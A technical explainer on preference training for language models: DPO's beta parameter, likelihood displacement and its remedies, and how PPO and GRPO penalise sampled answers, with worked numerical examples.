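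However, $\beta$ also multiplies the whole gradient, so lowering it weakens every step. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. With $\beta = 0.01$, the trained model's KL divergence from the reference model was 0.54 per token. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.002 raised the divergence to 0.83, as the usual account predicts. At still smaller values the divergence fell again, and at the smallest the model barely changed.

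These values are far below the usual 0.1, and Adam partly hides the effect by rescaling gradients, so most developers can still rely on the rule that a higher $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. Kruzhilov's warning about the loss matters more widely in practice. Two runs with different values of $\beta$ and learning rates had almost identical validation losses, but one had moved about three times as far from the reference, and their win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark differed by about 14 percentage points. Log ratios, KL divergence and actual answers are therefore better than the loss for comparing values of $\beta$. Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by $\beta$ and shift it by a constant, which leaves the optimum unchanged.

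The parameter $\beta$ does not guarantee a limit on how far training can go either. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider a pair in which raters always prefer the same answer. The Bradley-Terry model can match a 100% preference only with an infinite difference in reward, so the optimal policy gives the rejected answer zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$.

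In small datasets, most pairs have unanimous labels. If 80% of people would prefer one answer, three raters will all choose it about half the time, and a file with one label per pair makes every preference look unanimous. A separate reward model usually underfits such data, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think protects PPO pipelines from overfitting. In DPO, the gap between the log ratios is limited in practice by the fading weight, the learning rate and the length of training. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the sigmoid loss with a squared one and aims for a finite gap, which is 5 when $\beta = 0.1$.

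### Why supervised fine-tuning comes first

Developers usually run SFT on the chosen answers before DPO and use the result as both the starting policy and the reference model. One reason is to bring the reference model closer to the source of the data. In Rafailov and colleagues' standard procedure, the reference model generates both answers and people compare them, but public datasets often contain answers from another model that the developer doesn't have.

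Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before DPO makes the log ratios more meaningful. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the implicit reward is undefined for answers to which the reference model gives zero probability, and poorly calibrated where that probability is small. DPO also trains only the difference between two answers, so it is a poor way to teach a model a format or domain that it hardly knows. OpenAI's guide also recommends running SFT first, and notes that a subset of the preferred answers can be enough for that stage.

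DPO also measures progress relative to the reference model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, explains that the loss could otherwise count preferences that the base model already had as progress from training. Including the reference gives every pair a starting loss of 0.693, even pairs that the model already orders correctly. A rejected answer that the model would almost never give therefore gets the same initial weight as one that it gives often, as with NPO.

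The loss can also be low when the model still prefers the rejected answer, because it measures improvement over the reference model. A difference of 10 between the log ratios means that training has multiplied the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by about 22,000. If the reference made the rejected answer a million times more likely than the chosen one, the trained model would still make it about 45 times more likely. The loss would be 0.313, as in the partly learnt pair above.

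### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled test, they trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and ranked them with a sentiment classifier, which gave six pairs per opening. Because the classifier supplied the true reward, they could compare how much reward each method earned at a given KL divergence from the reference model. DPO earned the most at every divergence, more even than PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores.

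In the second task, the models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with ones written by people. At a sampling temperature of 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO about 57%. SFT on the chosen summaries alone did not improve significantly on the starting model, so most of DPO's gain came from contrasting the chosen summaries with the rejected ones. In a separate check, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

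The third task used the Anthropic dialogues in which Hong and colleagues later found that SFT made rejected answers more likely. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with SFT on the chosen answers and then with DPO. Among the methods that needed little compute, only DPO produced answers that GPT-4 preferred to the chosen ones in the dataset. It roughly matched a method that used much more compute, sampling 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The model still invented facts after preference training. When asked how the United States entered the Second World War, it described an "all-inclusive association" of nations that never existed.

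These results made DPO popular, but they come from the team that proposed it and provide little evidence about much larger models. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning performed slightly better in most later comparisons.

The experiment most relevant to a developer considering plain negative weights removed the weight $w$. The reference model enters the gradient only through $w$, so removing it leaves a loss that raises the log probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one at full strength. Rafailov and colleagues call this baseline "unlikelihood", although it is the signed loss with weights of +1 and −1, not the bounded penalty that Welleck and colleagues introduced. On the Reddit posts, the model's summaries degenerated into the word "when", repeated dozens of times. The researchers left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because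 its answers were generally meaningless, which they attributed to lowering the rejected answers' log probability without limit.

They published only two sample outputs and no scores for this failure, but it fits the later experiment in which replacing KTO's sigmoid with a straight line ruined a model's reasoning. In both cases, the model collapsed even though the training data included good answers.

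### What DPO needs and what it avoids

DPO needs preference pairs and a reference model. For each pair, the training code computes the log probability of each answer under both the model being trained and the reference model, then combines the four values in a few lines. A simple implementation keeps both models in memory. Since the reference model never changes, a developer can instead compute its log probabilities once, store them and unload the model, which Lambert says halves peak memory use.

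DPO uses no separate reward model or critic, and the model doesn't generate any answers during training. OpenAI's version trains only on the last assistant message, so if the bad answer came midway through a conversation, the developer has to cut the conversation off after that answer.

A pair doesn't record how bad the rejected answer is, so DPO initially penalises a slightly clumsy reply as much as a dangerous one. Lambert notes that several variants of DPO try to correct this by treating pairs unequally. He also recalls that DPO took some months to catch on after its release in May 2023, partly because it needed surprisingly low learning rates. Its first popular success was Zephyr-β, an open chat model from October 2023. The developers of Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B later used DPO or a variant of it.

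## When preference training makes the good answer less likely too

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, so it can fall even as the chosen answer becomes less likely. Log ratios of −5 for the chosen answer and −15 for the rejected one give the same loss as +2 and −8, but at −5 the chosen answer is about 150 times less likely than under the reference model.

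Training can reduce the preference loss while also lowering the average log probability of the chosen answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Several teams had already seen it in ordinary DPO runs.

When the chosen and rejected answers both become less likely, other answers must become more likely. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if those other answers are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. If the shop's chatbot says "You have 30 days" less often and "You can return it within 30 days" more often, customers are no worse off. If it says "You have 60 days" more often, the training has replaced one mistake with another. In mathematics, where few answers are correct, almost any displacement is catastrophic. General chat has many acceptable answers, and DPO's good record there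 suggests that displacement is often benign.

### Trials with one prompt and one-word answers

Researchers had previously blamed displacement on small models, large datasets, long answers or the SFT stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested whether it could happen without most of these. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one word whether it agreed. After SFT on the preferred words, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives averages over ten runs with different prompts.

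| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen word | Gainers with the same meaning | Gainers with another meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | " Yes", " yes" | None |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | " No" | "Yes", " Yes", " yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | " Yes", " yes" | None |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", " No" | "yes", "Yeah" |
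| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes", " yes", " Yes" | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", " Sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the chosen and rejected words had opposite meanings, the probability went to other spellings of the chosen word, such as one with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to words with the opposite meaning to the chosen one. Skipping the SFT stage did not prevent displacement.

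These figures are the largest falls at any point in training, so they overstate the net change. In OLMo-1B's "Yes over No" trial, "Yes" gained 0.87 in the first five steps and was still 0.18 above its starting value after 100. The harmful phase can also be short. In the "No over Never" trial, "Yes" gained 0.40 by step 5, but by step 25 nearly all the probability was on " no" and " No". Stopping at step 5 would have left a model that often gave the opposite of the intended answer.

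### Training on refusals that reduced refusals

In a second experiment, closer to ordinary practice, Razin and colleagues tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests more reliably. They took about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and sampled two answers to each prompt from the model being trained. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. When both answers were of the same type, a reward model chose between them. The researchers then ran one pass of DPO with $\beta = 0.1$.

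Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The training had no competing goal, such as helpfulness, that could explain the drops.

Both models already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. DPO then pushed the probability of one refusal up and the other down, much as it had with "No" and "Never", and probability shifted to answers that complied with the request. Training only on the pairs with two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on the pairs with two non-refusals.

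The learning rate may partly explain the size of the drop. For each model, the researchers tried five rates and chose the highest one at which the loss ended lower than it began. Developers often use the loss similarly to choose a learning rate, but here it fell even though the good answers became less likely.

### Why similar answers cause displacement

A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, $h$. Every token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own list, the unembedding $W_z$. The token's logit is the inner product $\langle W_z, h \rangle$, calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

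When both answers are single tokens, a DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_w - W_l$, the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected one's. This changes the logit of every token $z$ in proportion to $\langle W_z, W_w - W_l \rangle$. If the two tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction removes much of what their unembeddings share, and the step may raise the logit of a token with an unrelated or opposite meaning more than the chosen token's.

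Suppose each list has only two entries: (−1, 1) for "No", (−1.5, −0.5) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes". The first entry might stand for agreement. "No" minus "Never" is (0.5, 1.5), so a step of size 1 raises the logit of "Yes" by 2 and the logit of "No" by 1, and lowers the logit of "Never" by 1.5.

| | No | Yes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85% | 13% | 2% |
| After one step | 70.5% | 29.3% | 0.1% |
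| After three steps | 24.6% | 75.4% | under 0.01% |

The loss improves at every step because "No" keeps becoming more likely relative to "Never". This example keeps the unembeddings fixed. Real training changes them too, which raises the probability of "No", so "No" becomes less likely only if the change in the hidden embedding lowers its probability by more.

For longer answers, the hidden embeddings along each answer matter too. Razin and colleagues summarise their effect in the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

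$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

Here $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings the model computes while reading the chosen answer, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one. Higher scores predict more displacement. If $H_w$ is (3, 1), a rejected answer with $H_l$ = (0, 2) gives a score of 2 − 10 = −8, and one with $H_l$ = (6, 2) gives 20 − 10 = +10. The formula simplifies an exact result in which each inner product has its own coefficient between −2 and 2. The researchers found that most of these coefficients were positive and set them all to 1.

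To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took five groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group separately. In every model they tried, the chosen answers' log probability fell more in groups with higher scores, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, so a complaint and a corrected version that differs by one word are not necessarily a risky pair. Computing the CHES scores takes only one pass of the model over the data, with no training.

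The score depends on answer length. Hidden embeddings nearly always have positive inner products with each other, so a longer rejected answer raises the score just by adding more terms. For filtering, Razin and colleagues use a version that divides by the lengths of the answers.

### Whether the squeezing effect is enough

Ren and Sutherland proposed that the squeezing effect causes displacement, since the chosen answer can be among the other answers that lose probability. Razin and colleagues object that this cannot happen in the simple classifier that Ren and Sutherland analysed. If the hidden embedding is fixed and training uses one pair of single-token answers, the upward push on the chosen token always at least offsets the squeezing, so the token's probability never falls.

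The objection is sound for that classifier, but it doesn't rule out squeezing in a real model, where hidden embeddings do change. The proof also doesn't affect Ren and Sutherland's measurements, which showed a shift towards the model's first choices during DPO. The two accounts are compatible, since similarity helps predict which pairs will lose probability and squeezing suggests where much of it will go. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) still bases its method on squeezing, and adds that the effect is disproportionately bad for answers in already unlikely regions.

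### Two accounts from 2026

In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) looked at which tokens lose probability. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO, most tokens had log ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest log ratio in each answer was typically around −10. A single token at −10 makes the whole answer about 22,000 times less likely, even if the probabilities of the other tokens don't change. This helps explain how DPO can improve a model's writing while the probability of the chosen answers falls.

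Im and colleagues also argue that no existing explanation covers methods both with and without a reference model. This is a little unfair to Razin and colleagues, whose theory covers both, although their experiments used only DPO and IPO, which have a reference model. Im and colleagues prefer the explanation that preference losses contain nothing to hold the pair's total probability steady. In their example, a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the data contain only a preference for B over A. If training cuts A to 0.1 and B to 0.2, the model has learnt the preference, but C, which nobody rated, now has a probability of 0.7.

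In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) treat displacement as routine and study when it destroys a model's output. They found that preference training adds nearly the same shift to the hidden embeddings of chosen and rejected answers. In four runs that collapsed, this shift alone lowered both answers' log probabilities by 15 to 65 per token but changed the gap between them by less than 3, so it hardly affected the loss. Eventually the shift favoured one token so strongly that the model repeated it endlessly. Adding the shift to an untrained copy of the model caused the same collapse, while random shifts of the same size did not.

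The token that took over was usually one to which the original model had assigned an extremely low probability, which is the opposite of what squeezing predicts. But these collapses came mainly from a loss that averages log probability over tokens and keeps widening the gap until it reaches about 42 per token. Standard DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ sums the log probabilities over the whole answer, so it stops at about 0.3 per token. Even after three times the usual training, only 1% of its samples were degenerate, and a reward model scored its answers higher than the base model's on 66% of prompts. This kind of collapse is therefore less of a concern with standard DPO than with a loss that averages over tokens.

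### Rewarding the chosen answer directly

The most common repair adds an SFT term to the preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right]$$

The extra term always pushes the chosen answer's probability up, but it prevents displacement only if $\lambda$ is large enough. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues tried $\lambda$ values of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The best was 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma. With a suitable value, the refusal rate no longer dropped.

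DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen answer has become less likely than under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\log \rho_w - \log \rho_l - \lambda \max(0, -\log \rho_w)\right)\right)\right]$$

If the chosen answer's log ratio is +2, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's. If it is −5, the penalty is $5\lambda$, and the model has to raise the chosen answer's probability to reduce the loss.

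ORPO, the method that Hong and colleagues proposed after finding that SFT also raised rejected answers, starts from SFT and adds a comparison:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1 - P(y)}$$

$P(y)$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so long answers don't automatically score lower. ORPO needs no reference model and no separate SFT stage. Its SFT term counteracts displacement, but Razin and colleagues did not test whether the term is enough to prevent it.

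### Weakening the push on the rejected answer

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, leave the chosen answer's term alone and multiply the rejected answer's log ratio by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-Shift}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \rho_w - f \beta \log \rho_l\right)\right]$$

The table shows how each repair separates the two states that DPO treats as equal, with $\beta = 0.1$.

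| Loss | Log ratios +2 and −8 | Log ratios −5 and −15 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| DPO with an SFT term, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.113 | 0.813 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.313 | 1.701 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.9$ | 0.335 | 0.356 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.5$ | 0.437 | 0.576 |

(The second row leaves out a constant that is the same in both states.)

DPO-Shift separates the two states only slightly when $f$ is close to 1, the setting Yang and colleagues recommend. They prove that, for one training step, the gain in the chosen answer's log probability over DPO is proportional to $1 - f$. The gain is positive when pushing the rejected answer down would also pull the chosen one down, as it did for 71% of the UltraFeedback test pairs they checked with Llama 3 8B. However, the model separates the two answers less well, and this drawback also grows as $f$ falls. In experiments with Llama 3 8B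 and Qwen2 7B, DPO-Shift raised the probability of the chosen answers and beat DPO on the chat benchmark MT-Bench.

A fixed $f$ weakens the push on every rejected answer equally, including those that the model still often gives. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* replaces it with a weight that depends on the rejected answer's current probability:

$$w_c = \sigma\left(\frac{\bar\ell - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

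Here $\bar\ell$ is the answer's average log probability per token, and $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ and $\tau$ are settings. With a floor of −2 and $\tau = 0.5$, an answer that averages −1 keeps 88% of its weight and one that averages −4 keeps 2%. This weighting suits old complaints about mistakes the model no longer makes. On MMMU, a test of questions about images, a 72-billion-parameter model scored 74.6 with this method and 71.1 with DPO. The method also changed the SFT stage and drew most of its rejected answers from the current model, so the weighting may not explain the whole gain.

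Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, uses reward scores to set how strongly DPO pushes down the rejected answer. In one example pair, the chosen answer scores 0.95 and the rejected answer scores 0.91, so there is little reason to suppress it. Varying the strength this way makes more sense than reducing it uniformly, but it requires a reward model reliable enough to distinguish a slightly worse answer from a bad one.

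### Holding the pair's total probability steady

Im and colleagues add a penalty whenever the two answers' combined probability changes:

$$\lambda \left(\log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)^2$$

Each $\bar\pi$ is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. In the example with A, B and C, the penalty would favour probabilities of 0.1 for A and 0.6 for B, which leaves 0.3 for C. Most of the correction goes to the least likely tokens, where most of the damage was. Im and colleagues report relative gains for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct of over 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and over 9% on general benchmarks. Their method, N-DPO, also adjusts DPO's own terms for length, which may account for part of the gains.

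Two other papers restrict the loss more formally. *C2-DPO* (Asadi, 2026) adds constraints on how far probability can move between the chosen and rejected answers. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, 2026) replaces the KL divergence in DPO's derivation with other measures and proves a condition they must satisfy to prevent displacement. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, performed about as well as DPO, so its main advantage is the stronger guarantee.

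### Filtering the pairs

These repairs all keep the same data, but Razin and colleagues trained with ordinary DPO on only the 5% of their refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This raised the refusal rate above its starting level, and by more than adding an SFT term did on the full dataset. They conclude that choosing better data works better than changing the loss.

Part of the benefit in this comparison may come from training much less. Five per cent of about 370 pairs is fewer than 20, so with a batch size of 32, one pass over them is a single update. Less training could explain why refusals didn't fall, but not why they rose by more than with the SFT term. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but when more were kept, refusals dropped again. At that limit, a developer with 300 pairs would keep 45 and discard 255, which wastes a lot of work if each pair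 took someone ten minutes to write.

It is easier to make the pairs distinct from the start. Razin and colleagues also built a dataset from human-labelled answers by many models, in which every chosen answer was a refusal and every rejected answer complied. Ordinary DPO on these pairs made the chosen answers more likely and did not reduce refusals. The learning rate was a fifth of the one used for the original pairs, so the data may not fully explain the improvement, but the result agrees with the CHES rankings, in which pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have the lowest scores.

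Public datasets are not always built so carefully. Yang and colleagues found an UltraFeedback pair in which the chosen and rejected answers were both "Female." An identical pair wastes an example but does no harm, because the upward and downward pushes cancel exactly. Near-identical pairs are more important to check. When complaints are turned into pairs, the chosen answer should fix the fault that prompted the complaint. The first pairs to drop are those in which both answers have the fault or neither does. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that similar pairs can still be useful. Its method tries small changes to the parameters and favours those that make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

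### Tests of the repairs by other teams

Li and colleagues tested three of the repairs, an SFT term, N-DPO and DPO-Positive, on a set of ranked driving answers where their own per-token loss had made Llama 2 7B collapse. With each repair, between 71% and 81% of the probability that training displaced at positions in the rejected answers still ended up on one rare token. The share of degenerate samples varied much more, from 2% with the SFT term to 18% with N-DPO and 24% with DPO-Positive. The SFT term, the simplest of the three, worked best by that measure, though this was a severe test with one model and an unusual dataset.

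Preventing displacement doesn't guarantee a better model either. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a comparison by a different Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat plain DPO after correcting for multiple comparisons. A reasonable approach is to start with plain DPO on distinct pairs, track the log probability of the chosen answers on held-out prompts, and read samples from the model whenever it falls. If the samples are still good, the displacement is probably harmless. If they are getting worse, the easiest fix is to add an SFT term.

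## How PPO penalises sampled answers

DPO trains on a fixed file, so a rejected answer stays in the data even after the model has stopped giving it. PPO instead penalises answers that the model has only just written. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the algorithm and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Five years later, Ouyang and colleagues used it to train InstructGPT. For a language model, one round of PPO has five steps:

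1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the training code records the probability it gave each token.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer.
3. The code subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at every token.
4. The critic predicts the reward at each point in the answer, and the code uses these predictions to compute an advantage for every token.
5. The optimiser makes several passes over the batch, pushing tokens with a positive advantage up and tokens with a negative advantage down. The code then discards the answers and starts again with the updated policy.

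### The KL penalty

In InstructGPT, the reward for token $t$ is

$$R_t = s_t - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $s_t$ is the reward model's score at the last token and zero before it, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the SFT model.

The second term lowers the reward for tokens that have become more likely than under the reference model, and raises it for tokens that have become less likely. Suppose the shop's chatbot now follows "You have" with "90" only 3% of the time, compared with 30% under the reference model. The log ratio is −2.30, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the term adds 0.23 to the reward whenever the model samples "90". This bonus grows as the mistake becomes rarer, until it offsets the lower score. The policy at that balance is the optimal one in DPO's derivation, which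 starts from the same objective.

Even with the penalty, PPO made InstructGPT worse on some public language benchmarks, so Ouyang and colleagues also mixed ordinary pretraining text into the updates.

### The critic and the advantage

The critic reads the prompt and the answer so far, and predicts how much reward is still to come. Ouyang and colleagues started theirs as a copy of the reward model. If $V_t$ is the prediction just before token $t$, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the advantage is

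$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = R_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Each $\delta_t$ measures how much the estimated total reward rises or falls when a token is added. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much later $\delta$ values count towards that token's advantage.

Suppose the chatbot writes "You have 90 days", where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and ignore the KL term.

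| Token | Expected reward before | Expected reward after | Advantage, $\lambda = 0$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You have" | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 | −0.60 |
| "90" | 0.65 | 0.05 | −0.60 | −0.65 |
| "days" | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With $\lambda = 0$, nearly the whole penalty falls on "90", and the harmless opening gets a small push up. A plain weight of −1 on the answer applies equally to both. But the PPO result depends on the critic's prediction dropping as soon as the mistake appears. With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the final reward minus the prediction made before the token, so the opening gets almost as large a penalty as the mistake.

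An advantage is in effect a signed weight that the code computes for each token. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* documents a commercial training service whose supervised loss takes a weight for each token. The service's PPO loss takes an advantage instead, along with the token's log probability when it was sampled.

### Why a good score can still bring a penalty

The advantage is roughly the reward minus the critic's prediction, so the sign of the reward alone doesn't determine whether an answer becomes more or less likely. Suppose the chatbot gives the right return period but forgets to mention the receipt, and the reward model scores the answer +0.4. If the critic predicted +0.7, the advantage is about −0.3 and the answer becomes less likely. An answer that scores −1 becomes more likely if the critic predicted −2, because its advantage is about +1.

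The zero point of a reward model is arbitrary because its training data only compare answers. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their model's scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero. Adding a constant to every score does not change the advantages once the critic has learnt to include it in its predictions.

PPO compares an answer's score with the model's usual score on the same prompt. That usual score rises as the model improves, so PPO may push an answer up early in training and push the same answer down later, whereas a signed weight of +0.4 always pushes an answer up. A developer who wants PPO to discourage rude replies therefore needs a scorer that rates them below the model's usual replies to the same prompts, because a score below zero is not enough on its own.

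When the reward model scores answers wrongly, PPO penalises the wrong ones. Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on raters whose judgements were not used in training, and the models predicted the preferred answer 69.6% of the time. The raters agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so much of that error reflects disagreement among raters.

### How the clipped objective limits a penalty

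Generating answers is slow, so PPO uses each batch for several updates. Schulman and colleagues found that repeating ordinary policy updates on the same samples often changed the policy destructively. Their remedy tracks how far each token has moved since the model wrote it:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{PPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

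Training maximises this quantity. The denominator of the ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's probability at sampling time, not its probability under the reference model. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer limit, and $\epsilon$ is usually 0.2.

Before the first update, a token with an advantage of −1 has a ratio of 1 and gets a push of −1, the same as from a plain negative weight. If later updates bring its ratio down to 0.7, the unclipped term is −0.7 and the clipped term is −0.8, so the minimum is −0.8. That value doesn't change when the ratio moves slightly, so its gradient is zero and the token, which has already lost enough probability for this round, is no longer pushed down.

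Now suppose the ratio has risen to 1.5. The unclipped term is −1.5 and the clipped term is −1.2, so the minimum is −1.5, which depends on the ratio. The push is 1.5 times as strong as at the start. It has no cap, so at a ratio of 5 it is five times as strong.

| Ratio | PPO, advantage −1 | Dual-clip PPO, advantage −1 | PPO, advantage +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | +0.7 |
| 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
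| 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 5.0 | −5.0 | 0 | 0 |

A token can become more likely despite its negative advantage because updates on other tokens change the same parameters. Schulman and colleagues designed their objective to keep pushing the token's probability down in such cases. It ignores a change in the probability ratio only when that change would improve the objective.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compares versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where an untrained policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, the best KL penalty scored 0.74, and the version with neither scored −0.39. One task accounted for the negative score.

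Clipping limits how quickly a penalty lowers a token's probability, but not how low the probability can eventually go. Each round starts again from a ratio of 1, so a token that loses 20% of its probability every round has about 11% of the original left after ten rounds. The limit also applies to each token separately. If each token in a three-token answer loses 20%, the answer's probability nearly halves in one round.

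The ratio is also a rough measure of how much the model has changed. A token whose probability rises from 0.010% to 0.013% crosses the upper limit, although no user would notice the difference, while one whose probability falls from 90% to 73% stays within the limits. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a structural flaw, since clipping is too strict with unlikely tokens and too lax with likely ones. It proposes limiting the change in the probability distribution directly.

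### Dual-clip PPO

The uncapped penalty matters most when the answers come from old copies of the policy. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in training an agent at Tencent to play the video game *Honor of Kings*. The system collected play from many versions of the agent at once. If an old version almost never chose an action and the current one often does, the ratio is huge, so a negative advantage produces a huge update.

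For negative advantages, they added a second limit:

$$\max\left(\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right),\; c\, A_t\right), \qquad c > 1$$

With $c = 3$ and an advantage of −1, the term can't go below −3. Once the ratio passes 3, the term is constant and the push drops to zero, as the table shows. Dual-clip PPO therefore discards the most extreme penalties, including those on actions that have become much more likely when they should have become less likely. These actions can be penalised again in fresh data, where the ratio is back at 1. According to *BandPO* (2026), a framework for training language models has since adopted the extra limit.

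### GRPO replaces the critic with a group of answers

A language model usually receives its reward only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every earlier one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives this as one reason for dropping the critic, along with its memory use. Its method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and judges each one against the rest:

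$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{d}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\bar r$ and $d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

Suppose six of eight sampled answers are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.75/0.433, or about −1.73, and each right one gets 0.25/0.433, or about +0.58.

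| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Total for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −2.65 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | −3.46 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

GRPO penalises each wrong answer more heavily when mistakes are rarer, but the total penalty is largest when half the answers are wrong. If all eight sampled answers to a prompt are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A chatbot that always gives the wrong return period would get no correction from GRPO until it happened to produce a right answer.

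GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it can't single out "90" as the critic can. Comparing answers within the group partly offsets this. If all eight answers are equally long and open with "You have", the six pushes of +0.58 and the two of −1.73 cancel exactly over the opening, much as the two pushes cancel in a DPO pair. Because the whole signal comes from this comparison, GRPO often samples far more answers per prompt than PPO does, as Lambert notes. The DeepSeek researchers used 64.

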